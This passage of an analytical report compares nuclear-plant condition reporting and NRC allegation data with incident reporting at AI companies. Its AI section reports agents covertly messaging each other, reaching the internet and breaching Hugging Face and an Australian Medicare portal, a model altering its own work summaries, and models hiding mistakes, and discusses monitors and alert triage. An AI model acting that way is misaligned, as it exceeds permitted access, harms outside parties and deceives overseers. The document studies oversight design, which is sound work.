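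A concern about one's own manager has a similar problem. Suppose a supervisor tells a technician not to write up the rising vibration on a pump. The vibration belongs in a condition report, where engineers can act on it the same day, but the supervisor's instruction belongs with the ECP or the NRC. A condition report about the instruction would start a public quarrel and might go first to the supervisor's boss.

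Other concerns must stay confidential for a while. If a worker suspects that a colleague signed for checks he never made, a report naming him would warn him before anyone could compare his signatures with the door records. The worker could still report that there is no evidence anyone checked a certain valve in May, so that the valve gets checked. A weakness in the plant's defenses against an armed attack needs to be reported in a restricted system, because the wrong person might read about it in the usual database.

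Even with a perfect corrective action program, some concerns would therefore still go to employee concerns programs and the NRC. In 2024 the NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, other users of nuclear materials and their suppliers. No published figure shows how many of them a condition report could have handled.

### Allegations site by site

The NRC separately counts allegations from onsite sources, meaning current and former employees, contractors, and anonymous callers, whom it assumes to be onsite. Counts for a few sites show how much the number can change in a year.

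| Site | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Lucie (Florida) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Quad Cities (Illinois) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Columbia (Washington) | 0 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| South Texas | 0 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Millstone (Connecticut) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The average was just under three per site in each of the last three years. That is very few compared with the hypothetical plant's 8,000 condition reports a year, and a few angry people can double a site's count.

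The NRC gives its inspectors two examples of allegation counts that may point to trouble: a sudden rise to at least double the industry average for the year, and a count more than three times the average for at least two years in a row. Four sites had at least double the average in 2024: St. Lucie, Quad Cities, Sequoyah in Tennessee with 8 allegations, and Harris in North Carolina with 6. Harris had received 5 in 2023, so its count did not rise suddenly.

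A count of double the average is weak evidence by itself. If every site had the same underlying rate and allegations arrived independently, three or four of the 56 sites would have six or more in a typical year by chance. The counts of 20 and 11 are harder to explain by chance, because the probability of even one site reaching 11 would be about 1 in 100. However, one dispute can produce several allegations, so clusters are more likely than this calculation assumes.

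The NRC adjusts for site size in its annual review of allegations. It looks more closely at a two-reactor site if the site's count is more than three times the median, which was three in 2024. Sequoyah, which has two reactors, fell just short with 8 allegations, and the NRC looked more closely only at St. Lucie and Quad Cities.

Among sites with operating reactors, only Columbia exceeded three times the average number of allegations from onsite sources in both 2022 and 2023. Its count then fell to 5 before rising to 8 in 2025, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* (2026).

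At South Texas, condition report numbers, which are partly public, fell by nearly half between 2017 and 2019. Onsite allegations then rose from none in 2020 to 15 in 2022. This pattern could reflect workers losing faith in the routine system and later turning to the NRC. But the plant may have moved minor matters out of the condition report series, the rise came three years after the fall, and allegations dropped back to 3 in 2023. One site is not enough to settle the question. Comparing the two series at every site would be worthwhile, but only the companies have the data to do it.

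### Trust or fear

A plant may have no allegations because its workers trust their managers, or because they think the NRC would not keep their names confidential or that nothing would change. Eight sites with operating reactors had no onsite allegations in 2024, but the count alone cannot show which reasons apply at those sites.

St. Lucie shows how the two can occur together. Allegations there rose from 4 to 20 in 2024. The NRC recorded 10 concerns about a chilling effect, 6 about discrimination and 5 about the corrective action program, and most came from employees and concerned the operations department. Half as many disputes would be unremarkable at a site in the middle of a reorganization, but the content of these allegations pointed to something more specific.

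An NRC team visited that June, interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that they felt free to raise concerns, though most were hesitant to use the ECP. A separate evaluation of the operations department, based on about 75 interviews, found that senior managers' behavior had created a chilled environment. Most operators would not use their chain of command to raise nuclear safety concerns.

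Twelve interviews can miss a problem that affects a minority. If one in ten people in those four departments had been afraid to speak, a random sample of twelve would have had a 28 percent chance of including none of them. Interviewing more people in those departments could not have revealed a problem in operations, because willingness to speak can differ sharply between groups in the same organization, as Edmondson found in hospitals.

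At St. Lucie, operators who no longer trusted their managers were still willing to talk to the NRC. If workers at a plant feared both their managers and the NRC, they would have made fewer allegations, and the plant would have looked better in the table. The NRC received 4 allegations about St. Lucie in 2023, which looked ordinary and could not have been used to predict what happened there the next year.

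Allegations later fell back. The site received 3 from all outside sources in 2025 and 2 in the first half of 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026). In March 2025, inspectors interviewed 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new problems with the safety culture. Since the interviews are consistent with the lower count, it seems more likely that the safety culture recovered than that workers stopped raising concerns.

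Allegations at Quad Cities rose from 3 to 11 without a chilled environment. Inspectors then spoke to 179 people, including first-line supervisors, and judged the environment adequate. The only allegation of a chilled environment was anonymous and too vague for the NRC to evaluate.

ECP activity also rose at both sites in the year their NRC allegations jumped. ECP staff at St. Lucie noticed more concerns from operations, and the ECP at Quad Cities received more nuclear safety concerns to investigate than in 2023. If workers were simply choosing between the ECP and the NRC, one would tend to lose cases as the other gained them. The increase in both suggests that an earlier problem sent people to both. If that problem was a failure in the ordinary reporting channels, the increases fit the argument that routine reporting reduces use of the ECP and the NRC. However, the two sites were chosen because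 their allegations had jumped, so they cannot show a general pattern.

The NRC's suggested interview questions are more useful than counts for learning why workers make few allegations or rarely use the ECP. Inspectors can ask whether it is "worth taking time" to enter problems in the program, whether people hear back, and whether they are satisfied with the response. They can also ask whether workers who dislike an answer can take it to a higher manager, and whether they are confident that the ECP will keep their names private. If two crews both make no allegations, that is reassuring for a crew whose members say that reported problems get fixed and describe recent examples, but not for one whose members say that reporting is a waste of time and that nobody uses the ECP because everyone knows who goes there.

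Inspectors who run focus groups need training in them, and everyone in a group should be at the same supervisory level, since few people criticize a manager who is in the room. The NRC also wants a mix of departments and experience, and mostly people who are not supervisors, which matters because managers are poor judges of safety culture. Surveys described in *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* found that managers almost always viewed it more positively than the people doing the work. A plant manager may therefore sincerely but wrongly take a low allegation count as a sign of trust.

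National figures are just as ambiguous. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) reports that NRC investigations of alleged retaliation increased in the year to September 2025 but remained well below pre-pandemic levels. Employers may be retaliating less, or fewer people may be willing to complain. The complaints are also hard to win. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the discrimination concerns it received in 2024, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of the few closed cases that had passed the initial test, 83 percent ended because the worker withdrew. Workers who have seen a colleague go through this process might decide not to complain themselves.

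### Millstone

The Millstone plant in Connecticut is the best-known case of workers turning to the NRC because their company would not listen. The NRC had already fined Northeast Utilities, which ran Millstone's three reactors, $100,000 in 1993 for harassing Paul Blanch, an engineer who had reported faulty pressure instruments.

In 1992 another engineer, George Galatis, noticed that Unit 1 routinely moved all of its fuel into the storage pool during refueling. The safety analysis behind its license assumed that only about a third of the fuel would go there in a normal refueling. The extra hot fuel gave the cooling system more heat to remove, and Galatis worried about what would happen if that system failed. He pressed the problem inside the company for well over a year. When he went to the NRC, he learned that its staff had long known about the practice. In August 1995 he and an advocacy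 group formally petitioned the agency, and in March 1996 *Time* magazine put him on its cover.

By then the NRC had put Millstone on its Watch List. All three reactors were shut down by the end of that month, and the company had to work through a long list of places where the plant did not match its license. In October 1996 an NRC review group concluded that Millstone's work environment had for years been unhealthy and intolerant of dissent. The group also criticized the NRC's own handling of workers' concerns.

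The fuel pool concern began as a technical problem that a calculation could have answered. The company's failure to answer it properly fits the third premise well. But Millstone also punished people who raised concerns, so it is impossible to tell how many workers went to the NRC because their reports got no answer and how many because they were afraid. The case also weakens the view that the NRC is a reliable last resort, since the agency already had the information Galatis brought.

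The NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for handling safety concerns from employees, and to pay for an independent organization to oversee it. The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, which checked the company's progress through its own interviews and reviews of cases. The recovery was measured against four criteria:

- Employees were willing to raise concerns.
- Line managers resolved the issues that employees raised.
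- The ECP was effective.
- Managers could recognize retaliation and deal with it.

Only the second criterion directly concerns the routine system. The company did not have to show that allegations had fallen. Such a target would have been dangerous because it would have given a company buying replacement power for three idle reactors a strong reason to discourage complaints. Counting willingness to speak as a success reduced that temptation, and the independent interviews made the result harder to fake.

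Millstone Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999. The plant's onsite allegations ranged from 1 to 4 a year between 2020 and 2024, about the industry average. During the recovery, the managers, the employee concerns program, the corrective action program and the level of outside scrutiny all changed at nearly the same time, so the corrective action program's contribution cannot be separated from that of the other changes.

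### The 2014 survey study

Comparing many plants can show whether Millstone's pattern is general. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, compared survey answers from 63 US nuclear sites with the sites' records. Morrow and Barnes worked at the NRC and Koves at INPO, which owned the survey data.

In the summer of 2010 the survey was e-mailed to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site. Of the 6,333 invited, 48 percent responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, about 46 per site. They rated statements on a seven-point scale. After removing weak or repetitive statements, the researchers kept 60 that fell into nine groups, including willingness to raise concerns, management commitment to safety, and what they called a questioning attitude. They then compared each site's average answers with its record in 2010 and in 2011.

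Sites with better safety culture scores had fewer allegations. The correlation was −0.21 in 2010, which was not statistically significant, and −0.36 in 2011. For willingness to raise concerns, the correlations were −0.16 and −0.38. Questioning attitude had the strongest correlation with allegations, at −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. The statements in that group include one that personnel "promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety". This closely matches low-threshold reporting, so the study is the closest thing available to a test of the substitution argument.

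In these correlations, sites where people were less willing to speak up tended to have more allegations. If fear were the main reason for low counts, these sites would have had the fewest. Morrow and colleagues suggest that workers who take concerns to the NRC may have less confidence in the plant's own processes for finding and resolving problems.

Fear among workers could also have contributed to this correlation, which weakens the inference. The survey invitations came by e-mail, and the researchers asked senior managers to announce the survey and encourage people to take part. At a site where workers were afraid to speak up, they might have given safe answers or none at all, and also made no allegations. Such a site would appear in the data as one with a good culture and few allegations, which would strengthen the correlation. The study cannot show how many sites were like this.

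One site had 66 allegations in 2010, when the average was 6, and a single extreme case can strongly affect a correlation among 63 sites. The researchers also calculated more than 200 correlations, so about ten would look significant by chance. The link with a questioning attitude is unlikely to be one of them, because it was strong in both years.

A model combining all nine groups of questions accounted for 52 percent of the variation in allegations in 2010 and 48 percent in 2011, or 43 and 39 percent after adjusting for the number of factors. Those shares are still large, but sites that did well on one group of questions usually did well on most of the others. In the 2011 results, after allowing for the other factors, sites where people thought that training was better and safety had a higher priority had more allegations. Good training is unlikely to cause allegations, so the model probably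 cannot separate factors that rise and fall together. Its estimate for a questioning attitude is therefore uncertain too.

The survey measured whether people thought their colleagues reported problems promptly, not how many condition reports they filed. People at some sites may have rated their colleagues highly even where workers filed few reports. The researchers say they cannot draw conclusions about cause because the survey took place only once. Even the 2011 results do not show that culture came first, because a site with many allegations in 2010 may have had both a discouraged workforce that summer and more allegations the next year.

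*An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (2006), which the Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the NRC, considered possible influence in both directions. It used human performance data to predict the state of a plant's work environment, then used allegations to predict human performance problems. Neither approach examines condition reports separately.

### Whether anyone has isolated the effect

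No published study appears to isolate the effect of routine reporting on ECP cases or allegations. This is hard to do mainly because good management can cause both high reporting and few allegations. Suppose a new manager at the invented plant thanks people for raising problems, finds the money to fix them and stops a supervisor from bullying his crew. Condition reports rise from 6,000 to 8,000 and allegations fall from 4 to 2. The end of the bullying might account for the whole drop in allegations, and the people who wrote the additional reports might never have considered going to the NRC.

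To separate the effects, a company would have to change how it handles reports while leaving other things alone. For example, it could start sending workers an explanation when their reports close. A company with several plants could introduce this at different times, in random order, and compare the plants that had started with those still waiting.

Testing whether better answers to reports reduce allegations would take a lot of data. Suppose that a plant gets three allegations a year, that two of them began as reports nobody answered, and that better answers would prevent one of those two, cutting the total to two. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop that size, a company would need about 40 plant-years of records before the change and 40 after it. No company owns enough plants to collect that quickly, but a study covering most of the industry could do it in two years. Employee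 concerns program cases would probably give an answer sooner if they are more numerous than allegations, though plants do not publish those counts.

The study would also have to track how many problems workers reported and ask them confidentially whether they felt free to raise concerns. Otherwise, a plant that answered reports politely while hinting that workers should keep concerns inside the plant would show the same drop in allegations as one that fixed the problems.

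## Low-threshold reporting at AI companies

Staff at companies that build advanced AI models often see something odd, can't tell whether it matters, and must decide whether to write it down, like the mechanic who finds a damp patch. In May and June 2026, staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, saw signs that its models were going beyond the limits of their tests. In July those models broke into another company's computers. OpenAI had ways to record such signs, but they differed from a nuclear plant's corrective action program in ways that affect how much of the nuclear system an AI company could use.

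### What the companies have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California and European Union rules and outlines its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI can learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press or a review of activity on its platform. Staff then decide whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident, set its severity and notify the right teams. Investigators look for the root cause, scope and impact. The company also works on longer-term fixes and can choose to hold a retrospective.

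These steps resemble a nuclear plant's, except that OpenAI's staff first ask whether an event is an incident, while plant staff open a record before deciding what the event is. OpenAI does not explain what happens to observations that fall short of an incident, which make up most of the reports at a nuclear plant.

OpenAI's staff policy (OpenAI, 2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm. Its examples include weak safeguards against known risks and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. OpenAI wants staff to raise such concerns first in ordinary work discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who is unsure or uncomfortable, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line, which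 lets Compliance reply without learning who the person is.

OpenAI's policy for raising concerns is closer to an employee concerns program than to condition reporting. It sets a low threshold for misconduct such as fraud or harassment, telling staff who are unsure whether something qualifies to "tell us anyway". For AI safety, it asks staff to escalate concerns that "are not being addressed through discussion and collaboration", which does not cover a researcher who notices something strange and has not yet discussed it with anyone.

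OpenAI also responds differently to the two kinds of report. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It notifies people who raise a safety concern once the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for this. The review checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI does not consider it a formal investigation.

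OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a third route, which the company added on September 16, 2026. Misalignment means behavior that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee may flag a case, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, and safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it set no timetable for complex ones. Employees can ask for a case to be made public, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

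Of the three routes, this one looks most like a condition report, because anyone can start it and the sorting comes later. But the tracks govern publication, so they rank cases by how soon OpenAI can describe them publicly, whereas a plant ranks reports by how soon someone has to fix the problem.

OpenAI released six case reports with the framework. In one, the company found 27 instances of an unreleased model altering the summaries it used to continue its own work. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The earliest case dated from October 2025, so the public learned of it about eleven months later. OpenAI called the six an initial set, not a full account of known cases, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*.

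Other developers have published less on this subject. Anthropic committed in its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy to let staff anonymously notify a designated officer of possible breaches of that policy, which is much narrower than letting them report anything they notice. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

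Companies have not made public how many problems staff report in a year, how each severity level is defined, how long reports stay open or how many close without action, all of which would help show whether any of this works. OpenAI has published only an outline of its incident plan. Through the voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asks companies how they identify incidents and other risks. OpenAI's answer, in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, describes methods such as structured scorecards but gives an outsider no particular problem to follow up. An outsider can learn more about small problems at South Texas, where NRC inspectors list the condition reports they read.

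### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all set deadlines for reporting such incidents to the authorities.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 1, 2026 |
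| New York, RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents of a similar kind | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (5 for a serious cybersecurity breach) | A voluntary way to meet duties that have applied since August 2025 |

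California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These duties correspond to the calls a shift manager makes to the NRC when a plant has lost its emergency power, rather than to the mechanic's report about a puddle. A company could meet all of them without recording any of its small problems.

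SB 53 comes closest to a rule on internal problems. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical incidents. This has some of the effect of Criterion V, which requires a nuclear plant to follow its own procedures. If a lab wrote a low reporting threshold into its framework, ignoring it could become a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, which also gives labs a reason to leave the threshold out.

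Large developers must also give certain staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, send monthly updates to those who use it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The channel is only for employees whose jobs involve the risk of critical incidents, which excludes most of the staff. A nuclear plant with a similar limit might accept reports from its safety engineers but not from its mechanics. OpenAI's policy does not mention monthly updates for safety concerns, though the company may send them. The policy does state that staff can use the California attorney general's hotline without notifying the company first.

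These duties did not clearly cover an incident on a German website in spring 2026. OpenAI's agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, took over a dormant wiki. OpenAI officials knew about it and did not disclose it, according to NDTV's account of Reuters reporting. The company later said that it had not considered the activity a security incident and that the activity resembled behavior it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki filled by agents does not clearly qualify as either.

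### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's technical report describes what its staff had noticed beforehand.

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a shared internal service to exchange messages with other agents, which OpenAI had not intended. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI does not explain what the team did with these observations. Responders traced a June 27 alert from a cybersecurity tool to a test in which agents were using the service in the same way, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

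Another alert followed on July 5, after the service stopped working. This time responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, made changes and told its supplier. The cyber tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant, although their responders had identified it on June 27.

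Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI staff to investigate, and on July 20 they found that credentials OpenAI's agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

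OpenAI therefore had a first sign 46 days before the intrusion began and a second 14 days before. The pattern resembles the emergency generator that fails twice, with different people handling each failure. If all three observations had gone into one system, a screening group meeting on Monday, June 29, could have put the weekend's alert next to the report from May. After July 5 it would have had a third, just as someone was deciding whether to restart the tests. (The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, when an on-call responder has fewer colleagues to ask.)

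It is less certain that the group would have stopped anything. The on-call staff in June had looked at the evidence and judged the test safe to continue, and Davis-Besse shows that a plant can collect years of reports about one problem and explain each one away. OpenAI wrote only that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

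OpenAI has since made a change relevant to the June decision. It now monitors models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the people paged are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On paper, this is stricter than the standard for a shift manager, who can keep relying on a pump with a reasonable expectation that it will work.

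OpenAI estimates that these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate comes from people who already knew what to look for, so it is probably optimistic. The company is also adding a protocol for misaligned behavior to its incident plan. The protocol will set out what staff must escalate, which teams respond and who can order a pause, all of which were unclear in June.

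### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal early on June 19, 2026, and retrieved some data that was not public. The portal was run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Nobody noticed at first. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

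OpenAI's security team had documented the event internally by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there read the message about 36 hours later during a daily inbox check, began checking the report the following Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

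OpenAI had no record of the event for 54 days. It told the agency 29 days later, and the agency confirmed the weakness 5 days after that. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Officials began to consider whether an offense had occurred.

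OpenAI searched old records for more cases, which a plant would call checking the extent of condition, and did so on a scale no plant could match. Without that search, it might never have found the June event. The 29-day delay is harder to defend. OpenAI was checking activity on several Australian government sites, which was not trivial, but Services Australia could test its own portal far faster than OpenAI could from outside, and did so in less than a week. A plant would have called the NRC within hours, before any cause analysis, and sent corrections later.

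Under OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, the company generally follows the recipient's own procedure for receiving such notices, so the choice of mailbox was probably not careless. That rule is sensible for a software bug that might be exploited later, but it suits an intrusion that has already happened much less well. A process that had classified the event by its consequences might have led someone to phone. A nuclear plant can call its regulator's duty officer at any hour, but a company whose agents can reach any website has thousands of possible recipients, most without a duty officer.

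### A condition report program for a lab

The software for a low-threshold program is cheap. What Is Nuclear's *Conditions Adverse to Quality* is a public example of a nuclear program run as an ordinary issue tracker, the kind programmers use to record bugs. Anyone who sees a possible condition adverse to quality opens an issue, and a quality team assesses it. AI companies already have such trackers, so the harder part is deciding what to record and who has to read it.

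At an AI company, a condition could be anything about a model, test, monitor or safeguard that differs from what was documented as intended, or that the observer cannot explain. The reporter would not need to show harm or know whether the model or the surrounding software was at fault. Conditions would include a test with the wrong settings, a monitor that was switched off for an hour, and an agent that finished its task in an unusual way.

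Staff, contractors, outside evaluators and automated monitors could all file reports. So could the agents themselves, since an agent may be the only witness to what another agent did. But some of the cases OpenAI published involved models hiding their own mistakes, so an agent's report would need to be checked, and the absence of one would not show that nothing went wrong. No agent should be able to edit or close a report.

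An on-call person with the authority to pause work would read urgent reports immediately and decide whether the activity could continue. Each working day, a small group from security, alignment research, testing and infrastructure would screen the rest, much as a plant's committee does. At least one member should have no stake in the release schedule. The group might sort reports into four levels.

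| Level | What belongs there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Odd but harmless, with a known cause | Record it and count it with similar reports |
| 2 | A rule or safeguard failed, with no effect outside the test | Fix it, with an owner and a date |
| 3 | The cause is unknown, the problem has come back, or an agent reached something it should not have | Find the cause, look for the same fault elsewhere, and pause related work unless someone can justify continuing |
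| 4 | The problem affected someone outside the company or disabled a safeguard against severe harm | Stop the work, tell those affected, check the legal duties, find the root cause and prevent a repetition |

Whoever closed a report would write to the reporter explaining why, and the reporter could reopen it. If the argument about nuclear plants also applies to AI companies, fewer people would need the hotline when reports get good answers.

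### Three invented reports

Suppose an engineer notices that a coding agent, told to fix one file, also changed the settings of another team's project. She reverses the change and files a report. The problem looks like level 2, but the screening group searches earlier reports for the same model version, finds two similar ones from the past six weeks, and raises it to level 3. The problem's owner finds that the agents' accounts have wider permissions than their tasks need, and that 140 other accounts were set up the same way. The company narrows the permissions on all these accounts and tells the engineer that it investigated because hers was the third such report. A month later, someone checks a sample of new accounts to see whether they have the wide permissions again.

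In the second case, a contractor finds that a test meant to run without internet access has been connected for nine days. The person on call stops the test. The report starts at level 3, and the group asks for the logs of all 400 runs. Six runs had contacted outside websites. Five only read public pages, but one submitted data through a form on a university's site, which raises the report to level 4. Someone phones the university that day, before the analysis is finished.

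The test results are also in doubt, as bolts are when the wrench used to tighten them later fails a calibration check, so the group marks any decision that relied on the results. The cause is a settings file copied from another test, and 12 other tests used the same file. The lasting fix is to make the software block any test whose network access differs from its written plan. Telling staff to check their settings would be a weaker fix, for the same reason as at the plant.

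The third report comes from a monitor. At 3 a.m. it flags 40 runs of a training job for concealment. The person on call reads several and sees nothing wrong, but she can't explain the alert either, so she pauses the job. In the morning, the group notices that an engineer updated the monitor two days earlier. Before closing the report as a false alarm, the group asks him to run the new version on old logs that people have already read and found harmless. It flags many of those too. The test shows that the alert was false and why, so the group closes the report at level 2 as a fault in the monitor.

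If the new version had passed the old logs, the report would have stayed open, and the job would have stayed paused until someone found an explanation or justified restarting it. Closing the report as "probably a false alarm" would have repeated Davis-Besse's mistake with its 1996 report.

Under these levels, the observation at OpenAI in late May would have been level 3 immediately, because agents had reached something they should not have. This supports the scheme less than it appears to, because anyone writing the levels now knows what happened afterward.

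### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies have no equivalent of Criterion XVI, and no license that a regulator could suspend. OpenAI can relax its 30-minute rule without asking anyone, which a plant cannot do with its 72-hour limit. No regulator offers AI companies the enforcement credit that plants get for entering violations in their corrective action programs. OpenAI's published account brought it closer attention instead. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios.

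The normal state of a model is also harder to define. The invented plant's cooling pump has a reference vibration of 0.12 inches per second, and two engineers who read 0.34 will agree that something has changed. An agent's instructions leave more room for disagreement because they don't cover everything. In one of OpenAI's published cases, a user asked for the source of an answer about lake sizes, which the model had calculated with a program. The model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file, and didn't tell the user. OpenAI counted this as misalignment, but another reviewer might have considered it clumsy and taken no further action. Labs can reduce such disputes by listing the systems and accounts an agent may use for each task, because it is easier to agree that an agent went outside the list than that it misread somebody's intention.

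A mechanic can replace a pump seal without changing the rest of the pump, but retraining a model to stop one behavior can change others. The company may also replace the model within months, leaving nothing for an effectiveness review to examine. Fixes to the permissions, tests and monitors around the model are likely to last longer. Labs have an advantage over plants in that they can run old logs through a new monitor, while plant staff can't go back and inspect a past leak.

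The volume of automated flags may be the most serious practical difference. Suppose a lab runs 10 million agent tasks a day, 5 of which involve something serious, and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand. The lab would get 10,000 false flags a day, compared with the hypothetical plant's 32 reports. At two minutes per flag, reading them would take about 330 hours a day, the full-time work of some 40 people, and only about one flag in 2,000 would involve something serious. Plant committees that use software to screen reports face the same problem, but on a scale hundreds of times smaller.

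Grouping the flags would help, because a single badly configured test can trigger thousands of them. If the 10,000 flags fall into 60 groups, each covering one task and behavior, a person could read a few from each. But a group that looks harmless can contain a serious case. A reviewer who reads 20 flags chosen at random from a group of 3,000 has less than a 1 percent chance of seeing the one serious case in it.

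Flags should therefore have their own queue, since researchers' reports could otherwise get lost among thousands of them, and a group of them should become a condition report only when it is new, severe or unexplained. A person should read every report that a person wrote, because there will be far fewer of these and each reflects someone's judgment that something was odd.

Pausing work on every unexplained alert is also disruptive. If a lab had ten severe alerts a day and staff could clear eight of them within half an hour, it would pause something twice a day. Managers would soon press for a higher alert threshold, and they would sometimes be right. The best evidence on whether to raise it is the record of past alerts and their causes, which is a reason to keep records of false alerts too.

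### Outside evaluators and resident inspectors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

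The pledge would have come close to the nuclear arrangement. NRC rules require a plant to give its resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. OpenAI gives its evaluators the resources each assessment needs, which can include models still in training, source code, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Apollo will also see behavior that the monitors flagged. OpenAI's list of resources does not mention internal incident records, so it is unclear whether evaluators could read the previous day's staff reports each morning, as resident inspectors do.

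Apollo is sending six people for four months, or 24 person-months of work, about the same as two resident inspectors in a year. Its researchers will know far more about deceptive models than a typical resident knows about pump seals. But Apollo will leave after publishing two reports, while a resident is still at the plant when a repair promised in March falls due in September. Apollo also has specific claims to test, including whether training rewarded models for working against their developer.

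Apollo and the NRC also publish under different terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The NRC withholds security and commercial details from its reports, but it does not need a plant's agreement to publish a finding. It can also order the plant to act, which no evaluator can do.

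An evaluator who stayed permanently, read new reports every day and could publish without attestation would be doing most of a resident inspector's job. Even then, the evaluator might not speak up about a problem, just as the senior resident inspector at Davis-Besse did not.

### Proposals for sharing reports between companies

Plants learn from one another through INPO and public reports to the NRC. Several people have proposed similar systems for AI. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research group, urged the British government to set up an AI incident reporting system. In 2025 Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical settings and considered how an American system for general-purpose AI might handle near misses as well as harm. OpenAI wants to develop shared disclosure criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies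 and regulators. It is also working on a proposal for reporting incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express.

A common model for reporting near misses is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for US aviation since 1976. Pilots and controllers report their own mistakes, NASA removes their names, and a pilot who files promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The system works partly because NASA does not regulate aviation.

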